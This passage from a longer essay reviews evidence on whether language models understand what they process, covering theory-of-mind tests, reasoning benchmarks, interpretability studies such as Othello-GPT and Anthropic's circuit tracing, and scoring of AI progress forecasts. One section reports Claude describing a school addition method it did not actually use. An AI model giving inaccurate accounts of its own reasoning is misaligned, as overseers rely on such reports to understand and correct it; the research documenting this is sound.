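Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks, and that a model's success rate can't be inferred from a few failures. He added that a model might fail when the bag is transparent because it doesn't understand transparency, rather than because it doesn't understand minds. Ullman had already addressed the point about averages, arguing that if a machine gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

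Kosinski's average is the relevant figure for how often GPT-3.5 will answer such questions correctly, but the failures Ullman found are good evidence that it lacked a general method. Kosinski's own controls later supported Ullman's conclusion about GPT-3.5, though much less so about GPT-4.

### What the failures mean

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the models went wrong. They used stories about transparent containers and gave the models two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 was right 22% of the time and GPT-4 20%. Explaining that anyone could see inside made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised the scores to 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, and adding that she recognised what was inside raised them to 54% and 90%.

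On this evidence, GPT-4's weak point was inferring that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is, which people do without noticing. One objection is that the last addition nearly gives the answer away. To check for this, Pi and colleagues changed one detail, so that the character recognised what the label said, and GPT-4 fell to 27%. It was therefore responding to what the character knew and not just to an extra sentence, but it had needed help with an inference that a child finds obvious.

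It is uncertain how obvious the right answers to these altered stories are. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried Ullman-style alterations on 757 people, who failed half of them. The GPT models again did poorly. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that if a model predicted a false belief about a transparent container, this would indicate that its developers had trained it on such tests. But if people also fail some of these stories, a model's failure alone can't show that it was trained on the tests or that it lacks a theory of mind.

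Strachan and colleagues also ran a wider set of tests, which included new items as well as published ones. GPT-3.5 matched people at taking hints and at explaining odd behaviour in stories, but did worse at recognising irony. GPT-4 beat people on all three. Both models did badly on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them, and the models were asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

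When the GPT models got this question wrong, they had nearly always replied that the story didn't give the answer. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could make the inference but hadn't given it as an answer to the original question. Meta's LLaMA 2 had beaten people on the original question, but further controls suggested that it tended to answer that characters didn't know, whatever was in the story. The original scores had wrongly ranked LLaMA 2 above GPT-4, so researchers need controls for failures as much as for successes.

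The models' results on other tests were uneven. In *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall against 86.1% for people, but it beat them on false-belief stories, the type most likely to resemble its training data. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), the small model GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action in a simulated situation where it had to act on what others believed.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated an experiment first run on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had withdrawn that model, so they gave the same stories to 41 models whose parameters are public. Only 14 of the models reliably responded to whether a character had seen an object move. The best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people, and scores rose by about eight points with a tenfold increase in parameters. The largest model had 32 billion parameters,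 so the results are weak evidence about the leading models. But they show that a model can learn some sensitivity to others' beliefs from text, and that this sensitivity improves with size.

### The claim of sparks

Microsoft Research published the boldest interpretation of such tests in March 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues described several months with an early version of GPT-4 and argued that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete version of AGI. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), they also credited it with "a very advanced theory of mind". Their claim was about GPT-4, and they used ChatGPT mainly as a weaker model for comparison.

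Bubeck and colleagues avoided standard tests, because GPT-4 might have seen them, and instead made up tasks and asked follow-up questions. When they asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid to spread the weight. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable one.

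This protects against memorised answers but gives up most other protections. The researchers chose the tasks, judged the answers and decided which to print, and they acknowledged that this approach was informal and subjective. They also worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Outsiders could not repeat the work because the version OpenAI released had gone through more training. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the paper used the format of research for publicity. The examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could do some surprising things, but they don't show how often it could do them.

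### New numbers and irrelevant kiwis

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models' mathematical reasoning by altering problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most of the 25 models did worse than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, scored only 0.3 points lower.

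Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points and that of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in written steps, by 17.5. The largest drop for any model was more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, not reasoning.

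In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Desi Ivanova and colleagues disputed Mirzadeh and colleagues' statistics. For most of the models, the drop with new numbers was small enough to be due to chance. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder for anyone. These objections weaken the result about changed numbers but don't apply to the kiwi problem. A better defence there is that people also expect every detail in a school problem to matter, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the altered problems. The result described the models of 2024 rather than a limit on the method, since AI systems were proving long-open theorems by 2026.

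### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly can usually answer the rest. If a model misunderstands in ways that no person would, correct answers to the same questions don't show that it understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

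Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, explained an alternating rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

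The failure rate was 40% both for producing examples and for editing them. For recognising examples it was 55%, but on a scale where random guessing would score 100%. Guessing gets half of these questions wrong, so a rate of 55% means only about 27% of the answers were wrong.

The gap between defining a concept and using it is evidence against inferring understanding from a good explanation, as many ChatGPT users did. It is less clear whether the gap is peculiar to machines. Many students can define confirmation bias but miss it in an example. The argument depends on people having a much smaller gap, which the study mostly assumes rather than measures.

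### The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025 the leading developers had trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on puzzles whose difficulty could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

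Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain difficulty the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on how the models reason.

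The quickest reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author beside Alex Lawsen. It pointed out that a full list of moves could exceed the models' output limit, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints the moves. It also noted that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models had scored zero for failing these puzzles. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about the river puzzles was correct.

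Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time, so the output limit did not fully explain the difficulty.

A fall to zero need not mean that a model has no grasp of the puzzle. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the solution, its chance of success is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

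- 3 disks, 7 moves: 93%
- 7 disks, 127 moves: 28%
- 10 disks, 1,023 moves: 0.003%

To solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi half the time, a model would need to get 99.93% of moves right. Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system can be designed to overcome this kind of unreliability. They gave copies of a small model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had the copies vote on each move. The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The whole system achieved this, not the model alone, since people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. The result also doesn't explain why the reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles got harder.

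### Failures that remain

Reasoning models have overcome much of the weakness Ullman found. Because his stories are public, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new one for each of his alterations and tried them on models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Models that reason before answering handled the changes better. The only complete failures were on the new versions of two of the cat stories, in which John could have seen where the cat was because the containers were transparent or the cat was on top of them. De Haan and colleagues think the models have become more reliable at finding the answer but have not acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. That distinction may matter little for forecasting, since employers need correct answers.

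Games can test models without a fixed answer to memorise. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk. An adaptive program played the employer, who decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it caught up when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before each move. In a version of rock-paper-scissors that used meaningless letters as moves, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of three levels of sophistication and did better than the human players.

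A higher score did not always mean that a model was better at predicting its opponent. The same prompt raised the average payoff of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been.

GPT-5 also made errors by applying what it had learned from the literature on these tests to a case that the literature didn't fit. For a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked it to predict people's answers about a story in which a violin is moved from one of four containers to another while its owner is away. GPT-5 predicted that 80% to 85% of people would expect the owner to look in the original container, but 59% to 71% did. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning cited published findings, which mostly come from simpler stories with two containers.

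GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and stronger models have come out since, so some of these failures may already be gone. The failure on the transparent container test has lasted longest. GPT-3.5 failed the test in February 2023, and models still failed a new version of it three years later.

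## Evidence from inside the models

Test scores don't show whether a model reached an answer through an internal representation of its subject or by some other route. Researchers examining the insides of models have found a board position in a network trained only on lists of moves, rough maps and dates in Meta's Llama 2, and intermediate steps of reasoning in Anthropic's Claude. They have also built models that give good directions without an accurate internal street map, and others that predict orbits without an internal law of gravity. The representations found are often partial and fitted to the model's training task. None of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has never published its parameters.

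### Reading and changing internal activity

On the model-based account, understanding depends on a system's internals, and systems with very different internals can give the same answers. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is off limits only once it is full. Anyone who scored the program on legal moves would conclude that it tracked the board almost perfectly.

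To look inside a language model, researchers record its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They then train a probe, a small separate model that estimates some property from those numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The x's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from examples with known answers. If the probe also does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

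A probe's success alone is weak evidence of a representation. The probe is trained on the right answers, so it may compute something that the network never did. The network may also not use the information. Similarly, someone could learn to guess chess players' ages from the handwriting on their score sheets, even though the handwriting doesn't affect their moves.

Millière and Buckner therefore ask for evidence that a model uses information as well as contains it. The usual test is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. A probe might read "plural" from a model's activations after "The keys to the cabinet". If erasing that information makes the model continue with "is" instead of "are", the model was using it. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number does impair subject-verb agreement.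 They also suggest that when a model makes a mistake, researchers can check whether the probe reads the wrong value and whether correcting that value corrects the output.

### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied a network that played Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs across the board, which a list of past moves doesn't give directly.

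1. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares such as C4. Nothing in the data said that there was a board, that C4 was next to C5, or that discs had colours. The trained network, Othello-GPT, named a legal next move 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% for an untrained copy.
2. To rule out memorisation, they trained it again without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It was still right 99.98% of the time on games it could not have seen.
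3. They trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with an extra layer of its own was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26%, so it could not have been reconstructing the board without help from the training.
4. They altered the activations until the probe read a board with one disc changed, then let the network continue. Its predicted moves now fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. If the change had had no effect, the average would have been 2.68.

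The fourth step also worked on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network's training had included neither these positions nor any sequence of moves leading to them, so the result is hard to explain as recall.

Linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%, so a sceptic could still suspect that the more complicated probe was computing part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier probes had been trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc that stays black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum of the model's activations can't correctly identify black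 discs on both turns. A linear probe trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" got up to 99.6% of them right, compared with 75% for the colours.

This also made the intervention much simpler. To change a square, they added one vector to the activations:

x′ = x + αv

where v is the direction that stands for "mine", for instance, at that square, and α sets the strength. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate method had done.

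Othello-GPT does not always work from the board. From about mid-game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the full position. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough on a crowded board, where an empty square is more likely to be legal. Changing the recorded board still changed the moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods. Millière and Buckner cite later work that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. They add that there is no evidence that it plays out future moves, which some cognitive scientists would require of a world model.

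Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report the same finding in other networks. They trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and all of them learned the layout of the board. Together these results refute the claim that training on sequences can only produce surface statistics. They do not show how far models form similar representations from ordinary text, which describes a much less orderly world than a board of 64 squares.

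### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map of the world inside Llama 2, a series of models that Meta trained on text. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-3.5, since Meta reported that it scored 68.9% on the MMLU benchmark and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%.

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through Llama-2-70B and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's internal activations. For places not used to train the probes, the predictions explained 91% of the variation in position. The figure was 84% for the years in which historical people died, 89% for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 36% for places within New York City,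 many of which are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark raise a good objection to their own map. The model might store only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where the middle of each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. The result would look like a decent world map even if the model contained no geography beyond country names.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with all the places in one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the country raised the share from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

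"Language Models Represent Space and Time" provides less evidence than the Othello-GPT work that a model uses its internal representations. It reports a neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model whose activity followed release dates. When the neuron was fixed at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a song, a film and a book in sentences ending with "was written in 19". This shows that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts, but three works are a small sample.

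*World Properties without World Models* (2026) extends this objection by rerunning published analyses of this kind with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found in 2021 that several early language models predicted the coordinates of cities no better than such embeddings did. If embeddings do nearly as well as language models, a probe's success may show only that writers mention neighbouring cities together. Where language models do better, the paper distinguishes sorting places into countries from ordering them within a country, since a real map needs both.

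This is a fair test of whether a model has done anything with the geography in its training text. It doesn't count against the idea that text contains geography, since the embeddings also get their geography from text. It also does little to weaken the Othello-GPT result, because interventions showed that the network used its internal representation of the board.

### Tracing a computation in Claude

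Probes test for one property at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to follow a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku. This network used features, which are units that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which, then tested it by suppressing or swapping features in Haiku itself.

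One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised link between the two cities as well as the two-step route.

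The researchers also prompted Claude to write a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude ended its second line with "rabbit", and features for that word were active before it wrote the line's first word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the line ended with "habit". When they inserted features for "green", Claude wrote a different line that ended with "green". Claude had therefore picked the rhyme in advance and written towards it, although its basic training consisted only of predicting the next token.

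The arithmetic example is the most relevant to people who judged ChatGPT by its explanations. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and to add using whatever method reduced its prediction errors. A fluent account of a method is therefore poor evidence that the model used that method, even when the answer is right.

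These case studies are the successful ones, and the Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method also largely left out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The examples show that a language model can reason in two steps or plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

### Good directions and impossible streets

In their main experiment in 2024, which used taxi rides in Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of turns, such as "N, NE, E", that led from a starting point to a destination. One model was trained on only the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on random wanderings. All three produced valid routes at least 96% of the time for new pairs of places, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

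Their test for an underlying map doesn't require access to the model's internals. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, the same turns can legally follow both. A model with a correct map should treat the two routes alike and so get a "compression" score of 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-wandering model 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed above other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

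The faults had practical consequences. When 1% of the shortest-route model's turns were replaced with the legal turn it rated lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When 10% were replaced, the share fell to 6%.

Because the test uses only outputs, the researchers could also apply it to GPT-3.5. They gave several language models puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues determined the seating, gpt-3.5-turbo was right 83% of the time and GPT-4 every time. Two different sets of clues can leave the same seatings possible, and a solver that keeps track of the possibilities should then accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 was, if anything, less consistent in this respect, scoring 0.21 to gpt-3.5-turbo's 0.33.

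### Orbits without gravity

A second test asked what a model does with a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a network trained on simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but it took Isaac Newton's law of gravity to explain them and to solve other problems. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the law says that the force is proportional to

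m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the result was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different nonsensical formula. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

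The results were nearly identical for pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This weakens the argument that the network did poorly because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path, leaving little information about that mass in the orbits.

Three language models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a small version of the test, which gave them ten values from each solar system and asked for the rest. That result is weaker evidence of ignorance, because the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked.

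In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues returned to Othello and trained models further to output the whole board. The models often got some discs wrong, but the mistaken board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one, so the models had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had trained on.

### A second look at the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi models and found that the random-wandering model does contain an accurate map, so the implied street map had been misleading about it. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. They could also recover most of the streets.

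The model also uses this map. In one intervention, the taxi was one move from its goal, and Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's recorded location to another corner, one move from the goal in a different direction. The model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new corner in 93% of cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted random locations.

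The model's mistakes came from losing track of the taxi's location. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 activations, so their patterns overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true location grew weak. Another intersection's pattern could then be stronger, and the model would make a turn that was legal at that intersection but impossible where the taxi was. These mistakes were systematic, which may be why they distorted the implied map more than random mistakes did.

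Beckmann and colleagues then made the kind of correction that Millière and Buckner describe. They strengthened the signal for the true location after every move, and the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, so 28% still failed.

The two models trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps:

| Training routes | Valid routes | Compression score | Valid routes with 10% hostile detours | Intersections readable inside |
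|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

(The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues and the others from Vafa and colleagues.)

Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about the two models that had learned to give the best directions, and wrong about the third. The three are almost indistinguishable when judged only by valid routes. The seating puzzle results should be interpreted with the same caution, because GPT-3.5's low consistency could come from representing the seats poorly or from using a good representation unreliably, and nobody outside OpenAI can check which.

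### Partial models

The findings are compatible if a network can have a partial world model. Training rewards a network for learning distinctions that improve its predictions. Random routes approach and leave each corner in many directions, so predicting them well requires something close to the whole street plan. Shortest routes use far fewer combinations of turns, so partial knowledge of the streets is enough to predict them well. Likewise, a network can predict the next points of an orbit without representing force, and can find legal Othello moves while representing a few discs incorrectly.

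The model's task shapes even the good taxi map. The model uses similar internal patterns to represent intersections that allow the same turns, whether or not they are near each other. This is somewhat useful, because if the model confuses two such intersections, its next turn will still be legal.

On this reading, Othello-GPT has a model of the board that works for choosing legal moves but may fail for other purposes. People's knowledge can be just as patchy. Many drivers who know their way around a city would draw a poor map of it, and Vafa and colleagues did not test any human drivers. But people can usually tell when they are lost, and can stop to work out where they are.

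The "T" in Chen and colleagues' formula "S understands T" therefore has to be quite narrow. A language model may have a sound representation of a subject that its training text covers from many angles, but only a patchwork for one that the text treats in a few standard ways. A good conversation about the first subject is weak evidence that the model understands the second. Anyone who revised a forecast because they took ChatGPT's fluency on familiar subjects as a sign of general understanding was relying on this kind of evidence.

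### The state of the method in 2026

Researchers are still far from listing what a leading model represents. Anthropic said in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

The strongest results come from board games and street plans because researchers know the right answer for every position. They can check a probe against the true board and predict exactly what an intervention should do. Nobody has a comparable answer key for a user's grief or the point of a joke, so even defining a correct internal representation of them is much harder.

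The evidence about GPT-3.5 is indirect. Networks with the same general design and basic training can form and use representations of what their data describe, but it is unknown which ones GPT-3.5 had. Li and colleagues published the first Othello-GPT results in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The studies of Llama 2, Claude and the taxi models, and the later work on Othello, appeared after the release. People who revised their timelines that winter had very little evidence of this kind, and none about GPT-3.5.

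## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters before ChatGPT expected AI to take much longer than it did to answer questions, write essays and do mathematics. Forecasts made after ChatGPT were a little more accurate about language but still predicted far too slow progress in mathematics. In October 2023, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and AI solved one in November 2026. Other forecasts were too early. In 2016, researchers expected robots to fold laundry by about 2021, and in spring 2023, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI by January 2026.

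### The first scores

AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined as one of the best-resourced laboratories being able to do it in less than a year if it chose to. A public success therefore shows that the task was feasible some time earlier. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the task was not feasible, because laboratories may not have tried. It is therefore easier to show that a forecast date was too late than that it was too early.

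The 2016 survey did well at first. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, counted only tasks that someone had publicly achieved by February 2023. By that standard AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and the researchers' median answers implied about nine. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_n − o_n)²] / n

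Here p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast, they would have scored about 0.26 or 0.27.

The forecasts' score is respectable but less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen, and gave each a probability of 31%, would have scored 0.21. The researchers also tended to underestimate AI's progress at writing text and code, and to overestimate its progress at games and robotics.

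The 2022 survey looked much less accurate than the 2016 one when Scott Alexander scored both in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. AI had already done nine of the tasks in the 2022 survey, all of them before the median respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

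The count of nine early and none late is partly due to when the survey was scored. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so scoring it in 2023 could find only early arrivals. The eight tasks achieved before their 10% dates are harder to explain this way, because well-calibrated forecasts would have produced only about three in 32. But the errors weren't independent, as ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early arrivals.

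Three of the nine had happened before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander suspects that respondents judged how hard a task sounded and turned that into a number of years from the present, whatever year it was. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would take five years to beat experts at answering easily searchable questions. In 2022 the median was still four and a half years. AI did it in 2022, so the first forecast was off by a year and the second by about four years.

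### Tasks from the 2022 and 2023 surveys

The table gives the year by which each survey put the chance of AI doing a task at 50%, and the best available judgement of when AI did it.

| Task | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2025 | 2025 | Between 2021 and 2024, depending on the judge |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2025 | 2025–2028 | 2023 |
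| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2027 | 2025–2028 | 2022 |
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | not asked | by 2028 | Probably by August 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2027 | 2028–2030 | Not confirmed |
| Write fiction good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2032 | about 2030 | Not confirmed |
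| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2027 | 2030–2033 | By July 2026 at the latest |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | not asked | 2040 | Not confirmed |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | not asked | 2042 | Partly |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2037 | 2045 | Nearly, in 2026 |
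| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | not asked | 2050 | November 2026 |

The two survey columns are not strictly comparable because the 2022 dates are the median answers Alexander lists, while the 2023 dates come from Grace and colleagues' averaged curves. The method affects the date for Python code, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts at about 2027 for the 2022 survey, two years later than Alexander's median. The ranges in the 2023 column are inferred from the order in which Grace and colleagues rank the tasks and from the few tasks with a published year. For instance, they rank the essay after Python code and before fine-tuning a model.

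Some of the verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the task. The Python question was about a system given only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted. A language model has been trained on thousands of sorting programs, so a strict judge could say it has never met those conditions. Alexander dates the success to 2021, while 80,000 Hours says AI may have met the standard in 2023 and had definitely met it by 2024.

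The date in that row is based on results from the International Mathematical Olympiad rather than the Putnam. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had achieved perfect scores at the olympiad, as only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The olympiad is for school pupils, but its problems are hard enough that a system with a perfect score would very probably match the best Putnam entrants.

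The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The survey asked for a solution "without more input from humans", so a proof that people had helped with might not count. But there were other candidates that autumn. Anthropic says that in October one of its models, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Even on a fairly strict reading, the 2023 forecast was about 24 years too late.

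It is also doubtful whether AI has been autonomous enough to meet the description in the row on top-journal theorems, since the survey required AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them. In December 2026 a team of Google DeepMind agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, but the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them.

The best evidence on machine-learning research comes from August 2026, when AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten well-defined faults in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is part of what a conference paper requires, and it came 16 years before the forecast date. A paper also requires choosing a good question and recognising an important result, which models still do badly.

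Several forecasts may yet prove too early, including the one for bestselling fiction and those for robotics. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither result is strong evidence of how soon a robot will fold laundry as fast as a shop worker. The 2016 median forecast for laundry, 2021, was too early, but the dates forecast in 2022 and 2023 haven't arrived yet.

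### Whether ChatGPT improved the forecasts

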